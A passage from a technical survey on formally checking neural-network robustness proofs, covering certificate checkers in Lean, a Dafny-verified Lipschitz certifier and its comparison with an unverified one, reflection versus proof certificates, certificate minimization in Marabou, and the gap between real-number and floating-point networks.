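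A complete proof also has to show that the leaves cover the whole input region. The paper describes certificates in which Lean checks both this coverage and the bounds on every leaf, but the project's guide describes a weaker check. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, α,β-CROWN exports a file with an overall input box and, for each leaf, a smaller box, lower bounds and their thresholds. Lean checks that the leaf boxes lie inside the overall box, that the lists have matching lengths, and that each leaf marked as verified has at least one lower bound above its threshold. It doesn't recompute the lower bounds, so α,β-CROWN remains trusted for the hardest part. TorchLean's *Two-Stage Verification Workflows* says that these files "do not yet carry a fully checkable proof of the bound computation".

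The guide's list of checks doesn't include coverage either. A file for the false claim that the example's output always stays above 0.1 could contain two leaves, one from −1 to −0.2 and one from 0.2 to 1. The output is at least 0.2 on both, so the lower bounds are correct and the file passes every listed check. But the claim fails at x = 0, in the gap between the leaves. The exporter also computes the overall box from the leaves, so a missing leaf at the edge of the region would shrink the box. Users have to compare the box with the original query themselves.

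In the documented version, Lean can't check a branch-and-bound result from α,β-CROWN end to end. To do so, it would need to recompute the bounds on each leaf and test that the leaves cover the input region. The guide already proposes the recomputation. A coverage test is straightforward when every leaf is a box, but certificates for splits on ReLUs would be harder. A similar verifier, NY, exports CROWN certificates with exact fractions, and its developers report that a separate proof checker, Clean, can check them end to end.

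### What Lean proves and what users have to trust

The paper and the project's documentation separate what Lean proves from what it only checks or assumes:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Gradients and bounds for supported operations | Proved for real numbers |
| Translation from TorchLean programs to graphs | Proved for a restricted class of programs |
| Agreement between the two rounding models | Proved when all results are finite |
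| Graphics-card code | Tested against other implementations, but not proved |
| Arithmetic on the actual processor | Trusted to match the model |
| Importers for outside networks | Lean checks the resulting graph, but not that it matches the original |
| Arb, a library that bounds functions such as exp | Trusted for its bounds |
| α,β-CROWN's bounds on leaves | Trusted |

Some of the theorems are narrower than their names suggest. For example, one theorem is that FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention in transformers, gives the same result as ordinary attention. The paper's simplified listing defines the Lean version of FlashAttention as ordinary attention, so the theorem is true by definition. It specifies what the fast code should compute, but it doesn't show that the code on the graphics card computes it. In the current release, that code comes from LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library,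 and the proofs don't cover it.

A similar issue arises with Arb. Lean can convert Arb's bounds into exact fractions, but as TorchLean's *External Tools and FFI* explains, this doesn't prove that the true value lies between them. Proving it would take a further checker for the particular function or certificate.

Importing a network requires a different kind of trust. In the current release, users can add one line to a PyTorch or JAX model to have TorchLean capture its computation as a graph and check the graph's structure and types. PyTorch or JAX still runs the model. According to the project's overview, these checks don't prove that the graph matches the Python program or is correct on every input. The MNIST-FC test also relied on a Python script to convert each network and its query into a file for Lean.

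## A verified program that certifies each output: Lipschitz bounds in Dafny

TorchLean's theorem is about real numbers, but its compiled checker often uses floating-point arithmetic. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, avoided this mismatch with a certifier that compiles to ordinary code but does all its arithmetic in exact fractions. It needs no certificate from a verifier. It also doesn't track the network's behaviour over a region, which keeps it small enough to prove correct. The only information it uses about the network is one number for each pair of classes, which limits how fast the gap between their scores can change.

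The team wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The programmer states what each function requires and guarantees, and Dafny turns these statements into logical formulas for an automatic solver. When the solver can't find a proof, the programmer adds lemmas. Unlike Rocq and Lean, Dafny has no small kernel that rechecks the result, so the trusted base includes Dafny's translation, the solver and the compiler.

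### How fast a margin can change

The certifier proves local robustness for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, ε = 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels to change by about 0.011 each.

Suppose class j has the highest score on an input x. Its margin over a rival class i is f_j(x) − f_i(x). A margin Lipschitz bound for this pair is a number L such that, for any two inputs, the margin changes by at most L times the distance between them. Within distance ε of x, the margin can therefore fall by at most ε·L, which gives a simple test:

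```
certify x at ε  if  f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε·L_ij  for every class i other than j
```

With a margin of 1.0 and L = 3, an output passes at ε = 0.3 because the margin can fall by at most 0.9. It fails at ε = 0.34, where the margin could fall by up to 1.02. As with interval propagation, failing the test doesn't prove that a bad input exists.

The bound L comes from the weights. The operator norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖, is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. If two inputs to a layer are a distance d apart, multiplying both by M leaves them at most ‖M‖·d apart, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Passing through several layers therefore multiplies the distance by at most the product of their norms. In the last layer, each class has its own row of weights, and the margin depends only on the difference between two rows. For a network with n matrices,

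```
L_ij = ‖M1‖ · ‖M2‖ · … · ‖M(n−1)‖ · (length of row j − row i of Mn)
```

Suppose the example network returned h₁ and h₂ as the scores of two classes instead of adding them. The first layer turns a change of d in x into the pair (d, −d), so its norm is √2. The rows of the output layer are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference has length √2, so L = √2 · √2 = 2. The margin is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which changes at a rate of only 1. At x = 0.5, the test certifies the output for any ε below 0.25, although the class stays the same for any ε below 0.5. The bound is twice the true rate for the same reason as in range tracking, and the excess can also grow with depth.

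The method that Tobler and colleagues verified comes from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021). It uses a global bound L, which holds for every pair of inputs, so the program computes it only once per network. A local bound holds only near one input and can be smaller, but the program would have to compute a new one for each input.

On ordinary networks, a global L is usually far too large to be useful. Leino and colleagues trained a digit classifier in the normal way and found that it still classified 96.9% of test images correctly under attack at ε = 0.3, yet the bound certified none of them. They then trained a network with an extra output that scores highest whenever the certification test fails. Since this output is never the right answer, training lowers L. On the digit network trained this way, a search found inputs where the scores changed at 83% of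 the rate the bound allows, so the bound was fairly tight. The method therefore suits people who can train a network for it, while those with an existing network would usually need a verifier such as Marabou or α,β-CROWN.

### Bounding a norm from above

If the program underestimates a norm, L may be too small and the test may pass outputs that aren't robust. Leino and colleagues compute norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies an initially random vector v by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, and the estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current v.

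Take M = diag(3, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Its norm is 3.

| Iterations | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, because the stretch of one vector can't exceed the largest possible stretch. If a program stopped at 2.236 and used that as L, a margin of 1.0 would pass at ε = 0.4, even though the true limit on the fall is 1.2. Leino and colleagues write that the method "must be run to convergence" before anyone relies on it, but a program can't always detect convergence. Starting from (0, 1), for example, the estimate is 1 at every step, so it appears to have converged immediately.

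Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is easy to compute and never smaller than the operator norm. For diag(3, 1) it is √10, or 3.162. Replacing M with MᵀM squares the operator norm, so the square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is another upper bound on ‖M‖. Here MᵀM is diag(9, 1), whose Frobenius norm is √82, or 9.055, so the new bound is 3.009. One more round gives diag(81, 1), and the fourth root of its Frobenius norm is 3.00006.

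The bound improves because repeated squaring makes the largest stretch dominate the others. For a matrix with 128 rows, the Frobenius norm can be up to √128 (about 11) times the largest stretch. After 11 iterations, the bound is at most 0.12% too large. In tests by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram iteration takes more computation, however, because it multiplies whole matrices rather than a matrix and a vector.

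Without the iterations, the Frobenius norm is too loose a bound for the certifier to use. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that it would overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. These factors multiply across the layers, so L would be 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large and the certifier would reject every output.

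### Shortening the numbers safely

Exact arithmetic makes Gram iteration slow because the numbers get so long. The entry 3 in the example becomes 9, then 81, and after 11 iterations it has 978 digits. The Dafny program therefore divides each new matrix by r, an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, and truncates every entry to 16 decimal places. Multiplying by r later reverses the division but not the truncation, which could make the computed norm too low.

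Cutting to one decimal place makes the danger easy to see. Dividing diag(9, 1) by 9.055 gives diag(0.9939, 0.1104), which becomes diag(0.9, 0.1). The Frobenius norm of this matrix is 0.9055. Multiplying by 9.055 and taking the square root gives 2.86, which is below the true norm of 3. The program avoids this by measuring what it removed. In this case, the removed part is diag(0.0939, 0.0104), with a Frobenius norm of 0.0945. Adding that to 0.9055 gives 1.0000, and the final bound is 3.009, as before. In general,

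```
‖M‖ ≤ √( r · (‖shortened matrix‖ + ‖removed part‖) )
```

For each iteration, the program stores r and a bound on the removed part. After the last iteration, it works backward through these stored values and takes a square root at each step.

The computed square roots must also be upper bounds on the true values. Tobler and colleagues use Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess g for √x with the average of g and x/g. This average is never below √x, so the result is an upper bound whenever the loop stops. Starting from 2, the next three guesses for √2 are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

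### What the Dafny proof covers

The proof follows the structure of the program. Gram iteration is guaranteed to return a value at least as large as the operator norm. The code that computes L starts at the last layer with the length of the difference between the two rows, then moves back through the network, multiplying by one norm at a time. At each step, Dafny checks that the running product is a valid margin Lipschitz bound for the part of the network covered so far. This check uses a lemma that if r is a valid bound for the later layers and s is at least the norm of the layer before them, then s·r is a valid bound for all of them together.

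The function that tests an output has this guarantee:

```
If Certify(scores, ε, L) returns true, then for every network N and input v:
  if    N(v) = scores  and  L contains margin Lipschitz bounds for N
  then  N gives the same class to every input within ε of v
```

Certify receives only the scores, ε and the table of bounds. Because it doesn't receive the network or the input, it can test each output with little computation, but it can't detect when the scores and the bounds come from different networks.

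### Errors in the unverified certifier

Tobler and colleagues also examined the program that Leino and colleagues published. Apart from its use of power iteration, they found two bugs and a rounding problem, and showed how to exploit each one.

One bug affects networks with small weights. Power iteration rescales its vector to length 1 at every step by dividing by the current length. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to that length, so a vector that was already tiny ends up shorter than 1. In a layer with the single weight 0.00001, the computed norm was about 6% too low.

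The error can be much larger. The team took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last layer. Halving the input to a ReLU halves its output, so these changes cancel. The network was no more robust than before, but the computed bounds became very small. At ε = 1.58, the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified. The team found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images the program had certified. Someone could use this trick to publish a fragile network that appears robust to anyone who checks it with the program.

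The other bug concerns ties. To find the strongest rival, the code should exclude only the winning class, but it excludes every class whose score equals the winner's. If all the scores are equal, no rivals remain and the output passes at any ε, even though a tie is the least robust output possible because the slightest change can alter the class. Using gradient descent, the team found inputs with all-zero scores for all three of their image classifiers. In a network without biases, no search is needed because an all-zero input always gives all-zero scores. The Dafny certifier rejects ties because a margin of zero can't be greater than ε·L.

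The rounding problem occurs in a toy network with weights of around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest that 32-bit floating point can represent accurately. The computed bounds became exactly zero, so every output passed. The Dafny program's bounds for the same network were about 7 × 10⁻¹², much larger than necessary but safe.

Tobler and colleagues still recommend the unverified program for training, where a rough estimate of L is enough. They used it to train their own networks and then ran the verified certifier on them.

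### Results on three image sets

The team tested the certifier on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with 10,000 test images in each set.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Hidden neurons | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
| ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Correctly classified | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
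| Certified by the Dafny program | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Certified by the unverified program | 95.76% | 83.70% | 46.42% |
| Certified by the Dafny program and correct | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

The Dafny program certified almost as many outputs as the unverified one, so the safer bounds reduced precision only slightly. On MNIST, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the outputs were robust, only 1.72 percentage points more than the program certified. On CIFAR-10, attacks by Murray succeeded on at least 33.4% of the images, so about a fifth of the test set was neither certified nor refuted. This suggests that L is much too large for that network.

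A certified output can be robust but wrong. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified more than a fifth of the images that the program certified. Verified robust accuracy, the share of images that are both certified and correctly classified, is therefore more useful. It is only 35.95% for CIFAR-10, partly because the certifier accepts only plain networks of fully connected layers. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% at the same ε for more advanced networks, but the certification of those networks was unverified.

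Once the bounds are computed, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, including reading the scores and printing the result. With ten classes, the test needs only nine comparisons between a margin and ε·L, however large the network is. A deployed system could therefore certify outputs as it runs and treat uncertified ones with more caution.

The preparation is slow because the program multiplies large matrices of exact fractions. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, so MᵀM has more than nine million entries. Murray later reduced the time for this network from hours to 19.5 seconds. The new method does the large multiplications in 64-bit floating point and adds a proven limit on the rounding error. It also uses MMᵀ instead of MᵀM where that is smaller. Both lead to the same norm, and for this layer MMᵀ has only 512 rows and columns. The bounds agree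 with the exact ones to about ten significant digits. Murray proved the method sound in Rocq, but nobody has verified the Python program that implements it, so the faster program has a weaker guarantee than the Dafny one.

### What the guarantee assumes

Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny several textbook facts as axioms, without proving them. These include that the operator norm of MᵀM is the square of that of M, that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the size of the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. These facts are true, but a mistyped axiom could let the solver prove something false, and Dafny would not report an error.

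The proof covers only fully connected layers with ReLU and no biases. Adding biases should be easy, because a bias shifts a layer's outputs for any two inputs by the same amount, which leaves the distance between the outputs unchanged. Convolutional layers would take more work, although methods for bounding their norms already exist.

The theorem also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. The certifier's own arithmetic is exact, but the scores it receives normally come from a network running in floating point, and Murray found certified inputs for which the network's rounding makes the guarantee false.

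## Computing in the prover or checking proof objects: what each costs

The Dafny certifier needs no verifier and stores no certificate, but it works well only on networks trained to suit it. Marabou can write certificates for networks trained in the ordinary way, but these can be enormous, and another program still has to check them. Choosing between such designs means comparing how much a user has to trust, how long a run takes, how much data someone has to store, what happens when the untrusted verifier changes, and how much human work the soundness proof needs. Developers of proof assistants were arguing about most of these issues long before anyone verified a neural network.

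### An old dispute about reflection

In *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, Harrison compares two safe ways to make a proof assistant solve a new kind of problem automatically. In the first, a developer writes an ordinary program that builds every proof from the kernel's basic rules, of which the HOL proof assistant had eight. Nobody has to prove this program correct, because the kernel checks whatever it builds. In the second, called reflection, the developer proves the program correct once and then accepts its answers.

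Harrison found little evidence for the view, held by many researchers in 1995, that building every proof from basic rules was hopelessly slow. Most of the work in a difficult proof is search, which needs no logical inference. A program may go through millions of formulas to find a contradiction, but the path to it is usually short, and the kernel has to check only that path. Harrison expected the remaining slowdown to be a moderate constant factor. As a hard test, he implemented binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent logical formulas, using only basic rules. The result was about 40 times slower than a direct implementation. Only one major prover had reflection at the time, and its users seldom needed it.

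The point about search has held up well, and certificates depend on it. Other parts of the argument apply poorly to neural networks. Harrison named arithmetic as the main exception, because a prover that works only by basic rules must derive the sum of two integers that a processor can add in one step. Checking a network certificate is almost entirely arithmetic. Harrison also expected faster computers to solve many efficiency problems unless proofs grew too, which seemed improbable at the time. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) reports that certificates from solvers for logical formulas have since reached hundreds of terabytes.

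### The same procedures, implemented both ways

Chaieb and Nipkow measured the difference directly in *Proof Synthesis and Reflection for Linear Arithmetic* (2008). They wrote two decision procedures for Isabelle/HOL, one for integers and one for real numbers, each in a version that builds proofs and a version that uses reflection. The procedures decide statements about linear inequalities that may include "for all" and "there exists".

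The procedure for real numbers uses a finite number of tests to cover infinitely many values. To decide whether some x satisfies both 1 < x and x < 3, it tests the limits 1 and 3, the midpoint 2, and the cases where x is extremely large or extremely negative. Each inequality is either true everywhere or false everywhere between two neighbouring limits, so if all these tests fail, no x works.

On the test formulas for integers, the proof-building version took 463 seconds and the reflective version took 3.48, so reflection was 133 times faster. On those for real numbers, the times were 378 and 5.96 seconds, which made reflection 63 times faster. However, Chaieb and Nipkow timed the reflective procedures as ML programs that Isabelle had generated from the verified definitions, so a user who relies on those runs must also trust the code generator and the ML compiler. Chaieb and Nipkow (2005),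 in *Verifying and reflecting quantifier elimination for Presburger arithmetic*, had already found that such a program ran as fast as one written by hand in ML. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from running the arithmetic outside the kernel.

A proof-building program needs no soundness proof, but it is tedious to debug. For example, it can't combine the theorems 0 < x + 0 and 0 < x ⟹ 0 < 2x until it has proved that x + 0 = x. Developers discover such mismatches only when a run fails. Reflection takes more work at the start, including new definitions of things the prover's own code already handles, but Chaieb and Nipkow found the finished procedures easier to maintain.

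They also mention checking Farkas certificates, which they call very efficient. This didn't suit their problem because it can miss proofs about integers and can't handle arbitrary quantifiers. Neither limit matters at the leaves of a Marabou proof, where the question is only whether some real numbers satisfy a list of linear constraints. Their timings are for running a whole decision procedure, so the comparison may be different when checking certificates.

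A newer experiment, *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026), imports certificates for pseudo-Boolean problems, which are linear inequalities whose variables can only be 0 or 1, into Lean. It does this in two ways. One method turns every line of the certificate into explicit proof steps for the kernel. The other runs a verified checker by reflection, as compiled code. The rows below come from a series of graph problems.

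| Lines in the certificate | Solver | Explicit proof | Compiled checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.06 s | 1.15 s | 0.80 s |
| 233 | 0.05 s | 19.9 s | 0.93 s |
| 554 | 0.11 s | more than 60 s | 1.31 s |
| 62,924 | 29.3 s | more than 60 s | 200 s |

Explicit proofs are practical only up to a few hundred lines, and on larger problems they also run out of memory. The compiled checker handles much larger problems, but its users have to trust Lean's compiler and a faster, array-based data structure that replaces the proved one when the program runs. This reflective checker also took more work, adding about 2,500 lines of code to the roughly 900 for the basic definitions and their 15 soundness lemmas. Szeider keeps the explicit method for users who don't trust the compiler.

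### Leaving the search outside

On the largest of these problems, checking the certificate took almost seven times as long as finding it. Checking can still be faster than running the search inside the prover, where computation is slow, because a certificate can leave out every split, bound and rearranged equation that led nowhere.

In tests on the collision-avoidance queries, Imandra was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker. As a rough estimate, if Marabou's whole search slowed down by the same factor, a five-second query would take about twelve hours, compared with 25 seconds to check its certificate.

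Checking a proof object saves much less work when there is little search. CROWN with fixed slopes computes one bound after another, and the natural way to check a bound is to compute it again, as TorchLean does.

A hybrid design leaves the search to an outside program and runs a verified certificate checker by reflection. The user gets the power of the outside program and an ordinary theorem. *A Modular Integration of SAT/SMT Solvers to Coq through Proof Witnesses* describes an early version for Rocq, then called Coq, that checks certificates from the SAT solver ZChaff and the SMT solver veriT. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and an SMT solver also handles subjects such as arithmetic. The checker is modular, which keeps its soundness proof manageable and makes the checker extensible.

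The project became a plug-in called SMTCoq. *SMTCoq* describes a version that also accepts certificates from the solver CVC4 and covers bit vectors, arrays and linear integer arithmetic. These theories don't include real arithmetic, so network queries would need another module, perhaps one that checks Farkas vectors.

Lean's bv_decide applies the same design to fixed-width binary numbers. Lean's documentation describes the steps:

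1. Lean assumes that the goal is false and simplifies the resulting constraints.
2. A verified translation turns them into a circuit of logic gates, and Lean turns the circuit into clauses. A clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold.
3. The SAT solver CaDiCaL looks for values that satisfy every clause. If it finds some, Lean reports them as a counterexample and stops.
4. Otherwise, CaDiCaL writes a certificate in a format called LRAT, and a checker with a soundness proof goes through it.
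5. Lean combines the results into a proof of the original goal.

An LRAT certificate adds clauses one at a time and lists the earlier clauses that justify each addition. For example, given the clauses "p or q", "p or not q" and "not p", the certificate can add the clause "p" and list the first two as the reason. The checker verifies this by assuming that p is false. The first clause then requires q to be true and the second requires q to be false, so p must be true. This contradicts "not p", which completes the proof. The checker doesn't have to search for the relevant clauses, just as Marabou's checker doesn't have to search for the right multipliers.

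Users can switch from CaDiCaL to another SAT solver by changing a setting, and no Lean proof has to change as long as the new solver writes valid LRAT certificates. A related command, bv_check, reads a saved certificate, so people can recheck a theorem without a solver. Adding a new operation on binary numbers is harder. If existing operations can express it, one lemma is enough, but otherwise the developers have to write a new translation into gates and prove it correct.

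In a discussion between Carneiro, Srinivas and Böving (2025), Carneiro suspected that bv_decide relies on compiled code more than it needs to, because the kernel could evaluate small certificates itself. Böving replied that, as well as checking the certificate, Lean must confirm that the clauses match the original problem. It does this by repeating the translation, which relies on hash tables for speed. To prove a theorem about the network itself, a network checker would similarly have to derive the matrix A and the initial bounds as well as check the vectors.

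### How large a certificate has to be

A proof tree with n splits has n + 1 leaves. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and certificates are large even when good bounds prevent this. In the proof-minimization experiments of Isac and colleagues, certificates for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks contained an average of 302,021 vectors for leaves and lemmas. Each vector has one entry per equation in the query, or roughly 600 for these networks. If Marabou stored every entry as a 64-bit number, an average certificate would take about 1.5 gigabytes. The average also leaves out the hardest queries, because Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180.

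A better format could shorten many of these certificates but, for reasons from complexity theory, probably not all of them. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short, quickly checked certificate, one whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. The question of whether a network query has a violation is in NP, with the violating input as the certificate.

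Suppose that every UNSAT query also had a short certificate. In Manino's competition benchmark, each query encodes a 3-SAT formula, so a short certificate for an UNSAT query would also prove that its formula has no solution. Since every question in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, every "no" answer in NP would then have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

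This argument applies to every format and design. A proof by reflection can be short even when the computation is exponentially long, but then it is slow to check. The argument concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network needs a long certificate.

The choice of format can also greatly affect proof size for some families of problems. Szeider gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Proofs by resolution, the style of reasoning behind many SAT certificates, must grow exponentially with n, while proofs that add and divide linear inequalities grow only polynomially.

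Storage is a separate problem, and it can be avoided because a checker doesn't need the whole certificate at once. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* presents a tool that checks a SAT certificate in chunks while the solver is still producing it. This avoids storing hundreds of terabytes, but repeating the check without a stored copy requires running the solver again. Marabou's proof trees also look suitable for streaming, since checking a leaf requires only the query and the splits and lemmas on the path to that leaf.

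### Removing lemmas that a proof doesn't need

Isac and colleagues presented a minimization method at the VMCAI conference in January 2026. It first traces each leaf's dependencies and deletes the lemmas that no leaf uses. In the active leaf of the example, the vector (−1, −1, 1) uses only the bounds on aux₁, aux₂ and y, so the method can delete a lemma stating that h₂ ≤ 0.

A second step deletes lemmas that a leaf uses but does not need. Suppose Marabou has reached a leaf where x lies between −0.8 and 0 and the first ReLU is inactive. The input to the second ReLU is at most 0.8, so a lemma gives h₂ ≤ 0.8. With w = (0, 0, 1), the largest value of the combined expression is 0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7. Without the lemma, the checker would use the original bound h₂ ≤ 1 and get −0.5. This is still negative, so the lemma can be deleted.

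In general, the method sorts the lemmas by their contribution and removes the smallest first while the total removed stays below the margin. This removes as many lemmas as possible from that one vector. As printed, the algorithm also allows the total to equal the margin. At a leaf this would leave exactly zero, which a sound checker has to reject. An error like this doesn't affect soundness, because nobody has to trust the program that shortens the certificate.

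The best choice for one vector may not be the best for the whole certificate. Suppose a vector has a margin of 1 and uses two lemmas that contribute 0.5 and 0.6. Only one can be removed, because together they exceed the margin. Removing the 0.5 lemma saves nothing if another part of the proof uses it, so the method keeps it and removes the other. A global version of the method first tries to remove lemmas that depend on many others, since deleting one may make a chain of lemmas unnecessary.

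The table gives averages for the global version on six sets of queries.

| Queries | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s | +8% |
| Control systems | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s | +20% |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |
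| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7% |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8% |

Most of the reduction in size came from the first step, tracing dependencies. On the ACAS Xu networks, this step alone removed 80% of the vectors, and the second step raised the total to 82%.

The memory saved may matter more than the time saved. Marabou can delete an unused lemma as soon as it finishes the part of the tree where the lemma applies. The simplest version, dependency tracing alone, was the most useful on the ACAS Xu queries. With it, Marabou no longer ran out of memory on any query and proved 107 of them UNSAT, up from 82. The global version still ran out of memory on 20 queries and proved 96 UNSAT.

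Checking a proof can also take longer than verifying the query. For the digit classifier, Marabou's own C++ checker took 1,633 seconds on average before minimization, while Marabou took 1,278 seconds to verify the query. The much shorter checking times in the Imandra experiments were for certificates under 5 megabytes, produced without lemma proofs.

These improvements apply to the C++ checker. The verified Imandra checker does not benefit from them yet because it ignores lemmas. Minimization also does not remove leaves from the proof tree, so it does not prevent the tree from growing exponentially.

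Sparser vectors would also reduce the time needed to check the leaves. Isac and colleagues suspect that the time to check a lemma depends on the number of non-zero entries in its vector, and they suggest removing dense vectors first. The known limit of d + 1 non-zero multipliers for a system with d variables doesn't force any entry of Marabou's vectors to be zero, because the limit includes multipliers for bounds. Marabou's vectors contain only the multipliers for equations, and its queries have fewer equations than variables.

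### Proving the claim on a smaller network

Another way to get a smaller proof tree is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part certificate that the original network has no violation. One part proves that a smaller, abstract network has no violation. The other proves that the abstract network over-approximates the original, so any violation in the original would also appear in the abstract one.

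The abstraction comes from the verifier CORA, which removes neurons that have similar output ranges within a layer. To make up for the missing values, it adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer's bias, which becomes an interval. The abstract network then returns a set of possible outputs that includes the original network's output.

In the example network, suppose CORA removes the second ReLU. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0, so the abstract network computes y = h₁, which matches the original network exactly. For x between −1 and 1, h₂ ranges from 0 to 1, so the abstract network computes y = h₁ + p for any p in that range. At x = 1 this allows y = 2, which violates y < 1.5, but the violation is spurious because N(1) = 1. The verifier must then refine the abstraction, here by restoring the neuron, and try again.

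Marabou could prove the first part by treating p as an extra input. For the second part, a checker would receive the original query and the final abstract network, recompute the ranges with interval arithmetic, and confirm that the intervals in the biases account for every removed neuron. It wouldn't have to decide which neurons to merge. To avoid wasted work, any fast verifier could test each abstract network first, and Marabou would write a proof only after an UNSAT answer.

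CORA can build abstract networks and Marabou can produce proofs, but Elboher and colleagues leave implementing and evaluating the combined method to future work. They expect smaller certificates because the abstract network has fewer neurons. This is plausible but uncertain, since the interval biases also reduce the margin by which a claim holds, which can require more splits.

### When each design is preferable

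| Design | Trusted base | Running time | Storage | When the verifier changes | Soundness proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit proof steps | Kernel | Very slow for long proofs | Grows with the number of steps | New kinds of step need new lemmas and code | Separate lemmas for the rules |
| Procedure run by reflection | Kernel, plus the compiler for compiled runs | The prover does all the work | The network and the claim | No verifier involved | The whole procedure |
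| Verified checker that returns a verdict (Imandra) | Prover, file reader and whatever runs the checker | Fast search, slow check | The certificate | No change unless there are new kinds of step | The checker |
| Certificate checker run by reflection (SMTCoq, bv_decide) | Kernel, plus the compiler for compiled runs | Fast search; the check depends on how the prover evaluates it | The certificate | No change unless there are new kinds of step | The checker, in a form the prover can run |
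| Compiled certifier (Dafny) | Dafny, its solver, the compiler and the axioms | Long preparation, then milliseconds per output | One bound for each pair of classes | No verifier involved | The whole method |

When the computation runs in the prover, the user depends on no other program. The user doesn't have to store or convert certificates, switch off features of an outside verifier, or worry that a later version of the verifier will write a different format. The result is a theorem that other proofs can use. For a small controller with a few inputs, interval bounds and some splitting may be enough, and waiting a few minutes for the kernel is little trouble compared with maintaining a connection to Marabou. However, every improvement to the method needs its own soundness proof, so a team that wanted to match the leading verifiers this way would have to verify much of the functionality that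 makes them large.

Certificates work better when finding a proof takes a lot of search. The verifier's developers can change how it chooses splits, rewrite it for graphics cards, or even have an AI system write the code, and the checker's proof remains valid. But when the verifier uses a new kind of reasoning, such as bounds for tanh, the checker needs a new rule and a proof of that rule. Until it has them, the developers must disable the feature, and Elboher and colleagues note that this slows the verifier down. A user may therefore have to accept a slower answer to get a certificate.

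Whether the checker should run by reflection depends on how the result will be used. If a larger proof about a vehicle or a robot needs the network's property as a lemma, reflection in the same proof assistant provides it as a theorem, so it doesn't have to be assumed. If a regulator only wants a yes or no, a separate program is simpler and can have a small trusted base. Szeider describes CakePB, a checker for pseudo-Boolean certificates that a verified compiler turns into a standalone program. Its users don't have to trust an ordinary compiler, but its result can't serve as a lemma. A network checker built this way would avoid one weakness of running the Imandra checker as compiled OCaml.

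A compiled certifier makes the most sense when a system has to check each output at runtime, because neither a proof tree nor a kernel computation is likely to be ready within milliseconds. However, the developers must be able to train the network for this method.

Developers can also choose how much of the proof to store. For the example network, Marabou's certificate contains a split and two vectors of three numbers each. A reflective checker that uses interval bounds needs only the split point, 0, because it can recompute everything else. On a larger network, storing only the splits and slopes could save gigabytes, but the checker would have to recompute the bounds at every leaf. Its developers would need a bounding method that is tight enough to succeed there, and they would have to prove that method sound.

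## When the certified network is not the one that runs

All the designs compared so far prove statements about networks that compute with real numbers. Deployed networks usually compute in 32-bit floating point (float32), which keeps about seven significant decimal digits and rounds after every operation. The deployed program therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the theorem. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the implementation gap. Using exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't close the gap, because the result still applies to the real-number network.

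### How a sum can lose its answer

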